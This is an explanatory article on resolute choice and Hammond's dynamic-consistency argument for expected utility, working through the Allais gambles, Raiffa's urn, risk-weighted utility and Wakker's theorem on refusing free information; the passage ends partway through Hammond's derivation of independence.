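# Resolute choice and the dynamic-consistency argument for expected utility

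## What is the dispute about?

Resolute choice is a policy for an agent who makes several decisions in sequence. The agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it to the end, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Philosophers and economists discuss the policy mainly as a reply to the dynamic-consistency argument for expected utility, which the economist Peter Hammond developed most fully. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks an option by the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

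Many people make choices that no assignment of utilities can fit, and some theorists defend those choices as reasonable. The dispute is over whether such an agent's later choices must undermine its plans. Hammond argues that the agent will sometimes settle on a plan and later want to depart from it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The philosopher Edward McClennen replied that the agent can still carry out its plan, and can do so rationally.

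### Trees, prospects and plans

Both sides argue using decision trees, which are diagrams of decision problems. Squares usually mark choice nodes, where the agent chooses what to do, and circles mark chance nodes, where what happens next is random with known probabilities. Each path through the tree ends in a final outcome.

A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. A*p*C denotes a mixture that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise C, where A and C may themselves be prospects. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach. In a tree with chance nodes, a plan therefore has the form "if the coin lands heads, do this; if it lands tails, do that".

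Once an agent has fixed a plan, only chance affects the outcome, so each plan yields exactly one prospect. An agent at the start of a decision tree can thus rank its plans by ranking their prospects, as if it had a single choice to make. Decision theorists long treated sequential problems this way. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects that people can change their minds in real decision problems, since they do not usually commit themselves irrevocably to a strategy.

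### The axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a ranking of prospects agrees with expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms. The examples below mostly adapt those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who has no view at all on whether teaching two more people to read is better than, worse than or exactly as good as helping two more people reach the age of sixty violates it.
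- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who prefers a first job to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first violates it.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise.
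- Independence: a preference between A and B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of a third prospect C. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, he also prefers "Cardiff on heads, stay at home on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, stay at home on tails".

The continuity example also shows how utilities are assigned. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the traveller's indifference gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale, but once it is made, the traveller's ranking of prospects determines all the other utilities.

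All four axioms have critics. Continuity, for example, implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, although they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Hammond and McClennen disagree mainly about independence. McClennen's allies typically keep completeness and transitivity, so their agent still has a well-defined ranking of prospects, though not an expected-utility ranking.

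### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In the version that Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through, an agent faces two separate choices. One is between gamble 1, which pays $1 million for sure, and gamble 2, which has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between gamble 3, a 10% chance of $5 million, and gamble 4, an 11% chance of $1 million, each paying nothing otherwise. A draw from 100 numbered tickets could settle all four:

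| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $1M | $1M |

The most common pattern is to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 3 to gamble 4. People readily explain why. Gamble 1 guarantees $1 million, so it seems foolish to risk getting nothing by choosing gamble 2. With gambles 3 and 4, the agent will probably get nothing either way, so an extra 1% risk of that seems worth taking for a chance at $5 million.

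No utilities can produce this pattern. Write *u* for the utility function. A preference for gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires

*u*($1M) > 0.10*u*($5M) + 0.89*u*($1M) + 0.01*u*($0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*($1M) > 0.10*u*($5M) + 0.01*u*($0).

A preference for gamble 3 over gamble 4 requires

0.10*u*($5M) + 0.90*u*($0) > 0.11*u*($1M) + 0.89*u*($0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*($0) leaves the same inequality as before with its sign reversed.

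The table shows that the common preferences violate independence. Within each pair, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever gamble the agent picks. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 4, and gamble 2 to gamble 3. Let A be $1 million for sure, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Gambles 1 and 2 are then A and B, each mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, while gambles 4 and 3 are A and B, each mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires an agent who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 to prefer A to B, and hence gamble 4 to gamble 3, but people with the common preferences prefer gamble 3.

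This verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that winning nothing is the same outcome in every gamble, so regret at having passed up a sure million doesn't make it worse. The second is that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities of the prizes, so a lottery whose prize is another lottery is worth the same to the agent as a single lottery with the same prizes and overall probabilities.

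### Ulysses, and why his problem is a different one

The standard example of a choice made in stages is the story of Ulysses, who must sail past an island where the sirens' song makes anyone who hears it want to stay forever. At the first choice node, he can have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home to Ithaca with some humiliation, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he reaches a second choice node within earshot of the island, where he can continue home or stay. Before he sets out, he prefers sailing free and continuing home to being tied to the mast, and he prefers either to staying on the island. But he knows that the song will make him want to stay.

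A naive chooser starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether he will later keep to it. Naive Ulysses treats every path through the tree as open to him, so he gives the crew no order, hears the song and ends up on the island, the outcome he most wanted to avoid when he set out. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and chooses the best option given them. Sophisticated Ulysses uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first. He sees that if he sails free he will stay with the sirens, so he rules out the plan of sailing free and continuing home, and chooses to be tied to the mast.

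Homer's Ulysses is sophisticated, and few would call him foolish. But his foresight leaves him humiliated when he arrives, which a man who could trust himself would have avoided.

Ulysses, however, is untrustworthy because his preferences change. Before the song he prefers Ithaca to the island, and after it he prefers the island to Ithaca. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a more common case, in which someone always intends to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. She prefers the larger, later reward until the smaller, earlier one is near. In both examples the earlier and later selves disagree about the final outcomes, and neither the problem nor the remedy depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

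The agent in the dispute between Hammond and McClennen never changes its tastes. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, showed in 1968 how such an agent can still run into trouble. In his problem, as Lotito retells it, the agent draws one ball at nine o'clock from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize Q. If it is white, the agent chooses between A, a sure $1 million, and B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent announces which it will choose if the ball is white, and at 9:05, if the ball was white, it chooses.

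Suppose Q is nothing, and an agent with the common Allais preferences also prefers A to B in a straight choice. At 8:55, the plan to take B amounts to gamble 3 and the plan to take A amounts to gamble 4. The agent prefers gamble 3, so it announces B. The ball turns out to be white. At 9:05 the agent must choose between A, a million dollars for certain, and B, a lottery that may leave it with nothing, and it wants A.

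The agent's tastes do not change. Both before and after the draw, it ranks gamble 3 above gamble 4 and A above B. The draw only removed the branch on which both plans paid nothing, and the presence of that branch had affected how the agent compared A and B.

An agent that prefers B to A in a straight choice faces the same difficulty if Q is $1 million instead. The plan to take A is then gamble 1 and the plan to take B is gamble 2, so the agent announces A but wants B at 9:05. Whichever way an agent ranks A and B, it will want to abandon its plan with one of the two urns.

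The same construction works for other failures of independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but also prefers B*p*C to A*p*C. In a tree that leads with probability *p* to a choice between A and B and otherwise to C, the agent will plan to choose B but will want A if it reaches the choice. An expected utility maximizer avoids this reversal because the chance of C adds the same amount, (1 − *p*) times the utility of C, to both plans, and removing that amount cannot change their order.

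### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

Raiffa's urn poses a problem only if the agent, at 9:05, treats the choice between A and B as a new decision in which the orange balls no longer matter. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, called this assumption "consequentialism", and many economists have followed him. A less ambiguous name is "separability", which means that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

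Hammond uses the word "consequentialism" for a different condition. He holds that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Let *F*(*T*) be the set of prospects that the plans available in a tree *T* can yield, and Φ(*T*) the set of prospects that acceptable behaviour in *T* leads to. Hammond's consequentialism requires that Φ(*T*) = Φ(*T*′) whenever *F*(*T*) = *F*(*T*′).

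Hammond's consequentialism compares two whole trees, whereas separability compares a node inside a tree with the same node at the start of its own tree. Hammond covers the second comparison with a separate axiom, consistency in continuation subtrees, which requires behaviour at a node to be the same whether the node is treated as part of the original tree or as part of what remains of it. So Machina's "consequentialism" is closer to this axiom than to what Hammond calls consequentialism.

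The urn with no prize for an orange ball shows how separability differs from Hammond's consequentialism. In a variant, the agent must sign a binding order for A or B at 8:55. Both trees make only gambles 3 and 4 achievable. In the variant, an agent with the Allais preferences who favours A over B signs for B and so gets gamble 3. In the original, the same agent, if it is sophisticated, foresees that it will take A after a white ball, and it ends up with gamble 4. It respects separability at every node but violates Hammond's consequentialism, because the shape of the tree changes what it gets. A resolute agent gets gamble 3 from both trees, as Hammond's consequentialism requires. But it violates separability, because it takes B after a white ball, though it would take A if someone offered it the same choice with no draw beforehand.

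The word "consequentialism" has a still wider use in ethics, for the doctrine that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Recent work has not settled its meaning. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, defines it as evaluating an act solely by its possible consequences and refers readers to both Hammond and Machina for a detailed account.

"Dynamic consistency" here means that at each later node the agent follows the plan it first judged best. Lotito points out that some of Hammond's papers from the early 1980s contain a much weaker notion, on which every sequence of choices counts as consistent because it carries out some plan or other.

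### How the argument developed

The economic study of why people abandon their plans begins with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz left risk aside and considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. He showed that if the consumer later reconsiders his plan, he will confirm it only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise he will generally revise it, even though everything has happened as he expected.

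Strotz saw two sensible responses. The consumer can precommit, for example by signing up to a savings scheme that is hard to leave, or he can restrict himself to plans that he will actually follow. Strotz called this second strategy consistent planning, and Hammond later renamed it sophisticated choice. Strotz explicitly rejected a third response, because he thought it was not rational to keep following a plan that is no longer the best just because it once was. McClennen later defended a version of this third response for agents whose tastes do not change.

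Raiffa's urn example of 1968 extended the problem to risk. Hammond started from Strotz's version of the problem. In 1976 he separated the analysis from consumption and reduced it to a small decision tree about a potential addict. The addict's first choice is to take a drug for a while and then stop, and his second is never to start, but he is certain that once he starts he will not want to stop. Hammond took up risk later. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he proved that behaviour must maximize expected utility if it meets his conditions in every finite decision tree and varies continuously with the probabilities. In 1992 he wrote that the plan revisions that threaten other theories of risk are very like the inconsistency that Strotz had explored.

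Two replies followed almost at once. In one, Machina argued in 1989 that imposing separability on an agent whose preferences are not separable begs the question, because such an agent may regard a risk it has already run as consumed rather than irrelevant.

Lotito treats this as substantially the same proposal as resolute choice, formalized differently. In the chapter *Connections* of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) says he aims only to show that resolute choice is a pragmatically defensible solution for an agent whose evaluation of prospects does not fit expected utility.

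Hammond has kept working on the theory. He regards a 2022 article on avoiding predictably regrettable consequences as an advance on the 1988 paper, according to a quotation in Grilo's forum post about that paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026). Hammond (2026) discusses what he calls enlivened decision trees, which grow over time in ways that no one can model accurately in full detail.

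## How do naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers act in the same problem?

An agent that faces Raiffa's urn may want to abandon its plan, and how much this costs depends on how the agent chooses. Measuring the cost takes a definite rule for valuing prospects, one that permits the Allais preferences. Risk-weighted utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed and defends, is such a rule. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome that a prospect may yield and works up through the better outcomes one step at a time. Each step adds the gain in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes have utilities *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ, the prospect is worth

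*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The function *r* turns probabilities into weights. It never falls as the probability rises, and it gives impossibility a weight of 0 and certainty a weight of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of a gain counts for a quarter of the gain, so the agent gives little weight to improvements it may not get.

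### The agent and its plan

Suppose an agent has *r*(*p*) = *p*² and assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $1 million and 1.5 to $5 million. It values the four Allais gambles as follows. The last column shows the values that an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would assign.

| | Risk-weighted calculation | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 ($1M for sure) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
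| Gamble 2 (10% $5M, 89% $1M, 1% nothing) | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.9851 | 1.04 |
| Gamble 3 (10% $5M) | 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Gamble 4 (11% $1M) | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |

The risk-weighted agent has the common Allais preferences.

Suppose this agent faces the version of Raiffa's urn in which an orange ball pays $1 million. At 8:55, planning to take A (the sure million) after a white ball amounts to choosing gamble 1, worth 1, and planning to take B (the 10/11 chance of $5 million) amounts to choosing gamble 2, worth 0.9851, so the agent plans to take A.

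At 9:05, after a white ball, A is still worth 1. But B on its own is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, so the agent now wants B.

The preference reverses because the draw changes how the risk-weighted agent weights plan B's best and worst outcomes. Before the draw, plan B carries a 1% risk of nothing, which has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and a 10% chance of $5 million, which has a weight of only 0.01. Compared with plan A, plan B therefore gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and loses 0.0199. After a white ball, the risk of nothing is 1/11, with a weight of about 0.174, and the chance of $5 million is 10/11, with a weight of about 0.826. Plan B now gains 0.413 and loses 0.174. The odds of $5 million against nothing are ten to one both before and after the draw, and an expected utility maximizer weights the outcomes in that ratio throughout. The risk-weighted agent gives the bad outcome about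 twice the weight of the good one before the draw, but gives the good outcome nearly five times the weight of the bad one after a white ball.

### What each chooser gets

The naive chooser announces A at 8:55 and takes B at 9:05 if the ball is white. It so ends up with gamble 2, which it valued at 0.9851, when it could have had an option it valued at 1. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a myopic chooser as assessing each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. This chooser doesn't plan, and it also takes B.

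The sophisticated chooser foresees that it will take B but cannot stop itself, so it ends up with the same gamble as the naive chooser. But suppose a clerk sells binding orders for A at 8:55. An order would give the sophisticated chooser $1 million for certain, less the fee, instead of a prospect worth 0.9851, so it will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than 0.0149. The three utilities above are not enough to convert this limit into dollars. If utility rose in a straight line from $0 to $1 million, the limit would be $14,900, and if each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, it would be higher. The naive chooser would pay nothing for an order, since it expects to take A anyway.

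The resolute chooser also buys no order. It waits for the draw and, if the ball is white, takes A because it planned to. Its prospect at 8:55 is worth the full 1, and it pays no fee.

| Chooser | After a white ball | Value of its prospect at 8:55 | Most it would pay for an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | takes B | 0.9851 | nothing |
| Sophisticated, no orders on sale | takes B | 0.9851 | (none on sale) |
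| Sophisticated, orders on sale | must take A | 1, less the fee | 0.0149 |
| Resolute | takes A | 1 | nothing |

These values are the agent's own valuations before the draw. By its valuation at 9:05, the resolute chooser gives up a gamble worth 1.24 for a sure prize worth 1, and the naive chooser does well to change its mind. So the resolute chooser does better only if the earlier ranking is the right one to judge by, and McClennen and his critics disagree about whether it is.

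The sophisticated chooser relies on backward induction, which can be contentious. Gustafsson points out that the method often assumes that agents would choose rationally, and would go on trusting themselves to do so, even at nodes they could reach only by an irrational choice. The assumption isn't needed when the choice that backward induction recommends ends the agent's part in the problem, as buying the order does. Suppose refusing a cheap order were rational. The agent would then still be rational after a white ball and would take B. Because it can foresee this, it would be settling for 0.9851 when it could have had more, so refusing would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

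Nor is the conflict peculiar to an urn with 89 orange balls. Let *q* be the chance of a white ball and keep everything else the same. Plan B then carries a chance of *q*/11 of nothing and a chance of 10*q*/11 of $5 million, so at 8:55 it is worth

(1 − *q*/11)² + 0.5(10*q*/11)².

This exceeds 1 only when *q*, the proportion of white balls, is above 22/51, or about 43%. Above that share, the agent plans to take B and does so. Below it, the agent plans to take A but will later want B. The gain from being able to commit is largest when about 22% of the balls are white, at 1/51 or roughly 0.02 in utility. It shrinks towards zero as white balls become rare, since the agent is then unlikely to face the choice.

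### Why an expected utility maximizer has no conflict

An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities plans to take B, because gamble 2 is worth 1.04 to it. After a white ball it values B at 10/11 × 1.5, or about 1.36, so it still takes B. It would pay nothing for an order of either kind.

The agreement doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A plan's value is 0.89 times the value of the orange branch plus 0.11 times the value of the white branch. For plan B that is 0.89 + 0.11 × 15/11 = 1.04, which is the expected utility of gamble 2. An overall average can be calculated from the averages of its parts if each part has the right weight. A school's mean mark, for example, is the mean of its classes' mean marks, weighted by class size, so raising one class's mean while the others stay the same raises the school's. In the same way, improving the white branch while the orange branch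 stays the same improves the whole plan.

Under risk-weighted utility, replacing a branch with a single number can misvalue a plan. If the agent treats the white branch under plan B as a prize worth 150/121, or about 1.24, the plan seems to offer an 89% chance of 1 and an 11% chance of 1.24. The rule then gives 1 + 0.11² × 29/121 = 1.0029, which would put plan B above plan A. But the plan yields the same final outcomes with the same probabilities as gamble 2, which is worth 0.9851. A sophisticated risk-weighted agent can therefore work out its later choices from the end of the tree, but it must then value the whole prospect that those choices lead to.

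### Paying not to know

We can also read the same tree as a problem about information. Suppose that at 9:05 the agent must write A or B on a form, and may look at the ball first. What it writes takes effect only if the ball is white. If it doesn't look, it is choosing between gambles 1 and 2, so it writes A and gets gamble 1, worth 1. If it looks and sees white, it writes B, so looking leads to gamble 2, worth 0.9851. The sophisticated agent therefore prefers not to look, and will give up as much as 0.0149 in utility to stop someone from showing it the ball.

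This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's well-known 1967 theorem that an expected utility maximizer never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before choosing. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer to act on more evidence rather than less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces several forerunners of the theorem. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

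The proof is short. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all results, so the best it can expect is

max over *j* of [the sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*)].

An agent that looks can choose a separate act for each result, and expects

the sum over *k* of [max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*)].

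The expected utility of choosing after seeing the result cannot be lower than that of choosing beforehand, because the agent can always choose the same act whatever it sees. It is higher unless one act is best under every result. This comparison treats an act's expected utility as the average of its expected utilities given each result, weighted by how probable each result is. Risk-weighted utility does not allow that step.

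The theorem also assumes that looking is free and does not change the outcomes, their value to the agent, or how likely the hypotheses are. After looking, the agent must update by conditionalization, replacing each probability with the probability given what it has observed, and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* highlights a further assumption, that the agent is certain beforehand that it will update in this way. If it has doubts, maximizing expected utility can itself require it to turn down free and relevant information.

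In the urn, an expected utility maximizer neither gains nor loses by looking, because the colour of the ball doesn't affect whether B is better than A, and the agent writes B either way. The same numbers also fit a case in which information is plainly useful. An investor has $1 million and can stake it on a venture that has a 10% chance of returning $5 million and otherwise returns nothing. A free test comes out positive whenever the venture would succeed, and there is a further 1% chance of a false positive, so the chance of a positive result is 11%. Without the test, both the expected utility maximizer and the risk-weighted agent keep the million, which each values at 1. With it, both would invest after a positive result, when the chance of success is 10/11, and keep the million after a negative one. Taking the test therefore amounts to taking gamble 2. The expected utility maximizer values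 this at 1.04 and gains 0.04 from the test, but the risk-weighted agent values it at only 0.9851 and would rather go without the test.

A risk-weighted agent would take the test if it never gave false positives. The agent would then have a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of keeping the million, which is worth 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 1.005. The agent does not avoid information in general, and objects only to the 1% risk that a positive result will lead it to lose everything.

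### Wakker's theorem

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, every violation of independence leads to some case like the urn. Suppose the agent prefers B to A but prefers A*p*C to B*p*C. It has to choose between these two mixtures, and can first find out for free whether the event with probability *p* has occurred. If it finds out, it will choose B whenever the choice matters, and so will end up with B*p*C. If it declines the information, it will choose A*p*C, which it prefers, so it declines. Since expected utility maximizers never decline free information, an agent that meets Wakker's other conditions will always accept such information if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

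The result depends on whether the same event settles both mixtures, as it does in Wakker's set-up. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, observed that the agent's attitude to information may change if each mixture depends on a separate event, such as the throw of its own die. If C is better than both A and B, an agent that learns how both dice fell can pick a mixture that came out at C, so it has two chances of C instead of one. An agent that violates independence may well want that information. But Sobel accepted that such an agent can also face Wakker's kind of problem, and thought that this challenged its rationality.

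Referees objected that Wakker had tacitly assumed dynamic consistency. This would have made his argument circular, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence, which the argument is meant to support. Wakker replied that he needs to assume only that the agent will choose B after learning that the event occurred, because it prefers B at that point, and that it can foresee this. The agent need not approve of that choice in advance, and might wish to commit to A beforehand, but it has no way to do so.

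That reply describes a sophisticated agent. A resolute agent can look at the ball, see that it is white and still write A. Whatever rule it uses to rank prospects, looking never harms it if it reliably carries out the best plan available. It can decide in advance to ignore what it sees, so looking keeps all its earlier plans open and may add others. A naive agent also sees no reason to refuse to look. It expects to write A whatever it sees, but if it looks, it abandons that plan and ends up with 0.9851. Wakker's theorem therefore shows an aversion to information only in agents that both violate independence and choose by foresight.

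Resolute choice is awkward in the investor's test too. A resolute risk-weighted agent may see a positive result that raises the chance of success from 10% to 10/11 and still leave its million where it is. The test then neither harms nor helps the agent, whereas an expected utility maximizer would have profited from it. A critic may find it as strange to ignore the result as to refuse it in the first place.

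### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

Wakker hoped decision theorists would agree that a good theory should have people accept free information. Ordinary life seems full of exceptions, and the economist David Kelsey, commenting alongside Sobel, gave several. Someone might refuse a cancer test because a positive result would make medical insurance impossible to buy. Kelsey set this case aside because the information takes options away. He was more worried by the case of a person who may carry a gene that kills at about forty. This person declines a test to avoid living for years with the certainty of an early death, even though the result would not change the available options.

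Wakker replied that in such a case the knowledge itself seems to make life worse, so the outcomes with and without it differ in value. He thought the person should be indifferent to the test if the result affected neither what they do nor how good their life is. This reply works for the gene but not for the urn. The agent refuses to look only because it knows what it would do next. It doesn't fear seeing a white ball, and it values $1 million the same whether or not it has looked.

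Wakker admitted that his defence may look circular, since he can answer every apparent counterexample by saying the information changed something else. He suggested reading his paper more as a proposal about how to set up decision theory than as a proof that independence is rational. Kelsey made a related objection. He found the principle that more information is never harmful attractive, but thought a theory of rational choice should derive it from something more basic instead of assuming it.

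Buchak rejects the principle. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argued that looking for more evidence before deciding is sometimes not instrumentally rational, meaning that it does not serve the agent's ends. This happens when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gain from evidence that isn't misleading. The investor's test is such a case, because in risk-weighted terms a true positive adds 0.005 to the value of the investor's position and the chance of a false positive subtracts 0.0199. On this view, an agent that may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome may also refuse a test that introduces a new worst outcome. Buchak treats as a separate question whether such an agent falls short as an inquirer, for example by failing to seek evidence that would make its beliefs more accurate.

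This defence shows that refusing the test follows from the agent's attitude to risk, not from confusion or squeamishness. It will not persuade someone who already doubts that attitude, because opponents of Wakker and of Buchak can take the refusal as a reason to reject the preferences that lead to it. Neth's result weakens the appeal to a universal rule, since even expected utility maximizers should sometimes stay ignorant. But they do so because they suspect they will handle the evidence badly. The sophisticated agent at the urn prefers not to know even though it expects to update its probabilities perfectly and to choose what it then prefers. Its refusal is harder to accept because it cannot point to any mistake it would make after looking.

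### Can foresight vindicate the risk-weighted agent?

A defender of risk-weighted preferences may rely on sophisticated choice instead of resolute choice, since a sophisticated chooser never starts a plan that it will abandon. Richard Pettigrew and Briggs nevertheless argued that only expected utility maximizers are rational. In a reply to both, Buchak describes Briggs as arguing that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decision problems.

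The urn illustrates that loss. An expected utility maximizer can choose between A and B without knowing how many orange balls there are or what they pay. A risk-weighted agent that plans ahead needs both facts, because either can change which plan is best. Even a sophisticated agent, which will ignore the orange balls once it has drawn a white one, needs to know about them at 8:55 to decide what an order is worth.

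Real decisions make this worse, because almost every choice comes before other risks. The decision analyst Irving LaValle made the point about all violations of independence in his comment on Wakker. People who use decision trees usually cut them off at a convenient point and replace everything that follows with a single value. Without independence, this shortcut can change which first step looks best, as the false figure of 1.0029 did for the urn. LaValle concluded that agents who violate independence would need trees covering everything in the future that matters to them. He also thought they should compare complete plans from the start instead of working back from the end, although the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the tree.

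Buchak thinks neither critic's argument succeeds, but accepts that both reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Being hard to use is a serious drawback in a theory meant to guide people, but it doesn't make the preferences themselves inconsistent. A person may care about the overall spread of risks in their life and still only be able to approximate what that concern requires.

The fee for a binding order is a more direct problem. If the sophisticated agent pays $10,000 for the order, it receives $990,000 whichever ball it draws. If it had refused the order and taken A after a white ball, it would have received $1 million whichever ball it drew. The agent has therefore chosen a plan that is worse in every case than another plan available in the same tree.

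A defender can reply that the better course was never open to the agent. At 8:55 it can decide whether to buy an order, but not what it will do at 9:05. Given what it will do then, the order is worth buying. Gustafsson considers the same reply on behalf of agents with cyclic preferences. He grants that the first choice may well be rational given the agent's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent cannot rely on itself to take the better course. Likewise, in the urn case, foresight can justify buying the order without justifying the attitude to risk that makes the order necessary. Buchak's defender can accept the fee as a consequence of that attitude, or can argue, with McClennen, that the agent could have kept to its plan without an order.

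## How does Hammond derive expected utility from consistency?

The conflicts described so far involve one agent and one urn, but Hammond's theorem covers every agent whose preferences violate independence. It shows how an agent who judges acts by their consequences must behave across all decision trees, without reference to plans or fees. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thinks much of the controversy over ordering and independence could be resolved if people appreciated what the almost unquestioned idea of judging acts by their consequences implies.

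### The premises

The theorem is about a behaviour rule. For each choice node *n* of each tree *T*, the rule names a set β(*T*, *n*) of acceptable moves, which may contain more than one. Hammond imposes these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from a given stock of final outcomes. Hammond argues that a complete theory should handle even entirely hypothetical problems.
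- Non-emptiness: β(*T*, *n*) always contains at least one move. If the agent can decline to choose, the tree must show declining as a move.
- Consistency in subtrees: let *T*(*n*) be the part of *T* that begins at *n*. Then β(*T*(*n*), *n*′) = β(*T*, *n*′) at every choice node *n*′ in that part.
- Hammond's consequentialism: if *F*(*T*) = *F*(*T*′), then Φ(*T*) = Φ(*T*′).

Hammond works backwards from the end of the tree to construct *F*(*T*), the set of achievable prospects, and Φ(*T*), the set of prospects that acceptable behaviour leads to. At a choice node, *F* contains every prospect achievable after any of the moves. At a chance node, it contains every mixture formed by taking one achievable prospect from each branch and weighting it by that branch's probability. He constructs Φ in the same way but counts only acceptable moves at choice nodes. The construction multiplies probabilities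 along each path, so it treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery from the outset.

Hammond calls consistency in subtrees almost a tautology, because an agent that reaches a node faces only what remains of the tree. The condition differs from dynamic consistency. A naive agent satisfies it even when abandoning its plan, because after a white ball is drawn the agent chooses as it would if offered the same options on their own. A resolute agent violates the condition.

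Consequentialism is also close to a tautology if "consequence" is defined broadly enough. Hammond includes anything relevant to the decision, even a past resolution and whether the agent honoured it. He admits that the doctrine has content only once someone has fixed the set of outcomes. The proof compares trees with the same achievable prospects, but two trees that look equivalent may not be if $1 million taken in breach of a plan is a different outcome from $1 million taken freely.

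### Deriving independence

Take any two different prospects A and B, any third prospect C, and a probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. In tree *T*, chance moves first. With probability *p* the agent reaches a node *n*, where it chooses between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. In tree *T*′, the agent chooses immediately between A*p*C and B*p*C.

1. The agent can achieve the same prospects in both trees, A*p*C and B*p*C, so *F*(*T*) = *F*(*T*′).
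2. By consequentialism, Φ(*T*) = Φ(*T*′). So A*p*C is acceptable in *T*′ exactly when acceptable behaviour in *T* can lead to it.
3. In *T*, the agent gets A*p*C only by taking A at *n*. So A*p*C is acceptable in *T*′ exactly when A is acceptable at *n*.
4. By consistency, A is acceptable at *n* exactly when it is acceptable in a straight choice between A and B.

Write X ≽ Y when X is acceptable in a straight choice between X and Y. The four steps give

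A ≽ B if and only if A*p*C ≽ B*p*C,

which is the independence axiom. C plays no part in the final comparison because it is no longer achievable once the agent reaches *n*.

In Raiffa's urn, A is the sure $1 million, B is the gamble on $5 million and C is the prize for an orange ball. The agent's two plans are gambles 1 and 2 if C is $1 million, and gambles 4 and 3 if C is nothing. After a white ball the rest of the tree is the same in both cases, so consistency requires the same behaviour. Only three patterns are left:

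| Acceptable after a white ball | Acceptable from gambles 1 and 2 | Acceptable from gambles 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Only gamble 1 | Only gamble 4 |
| Only B | Only gamble 2 | Only gamble 3 |
| A and B | Both | Both |

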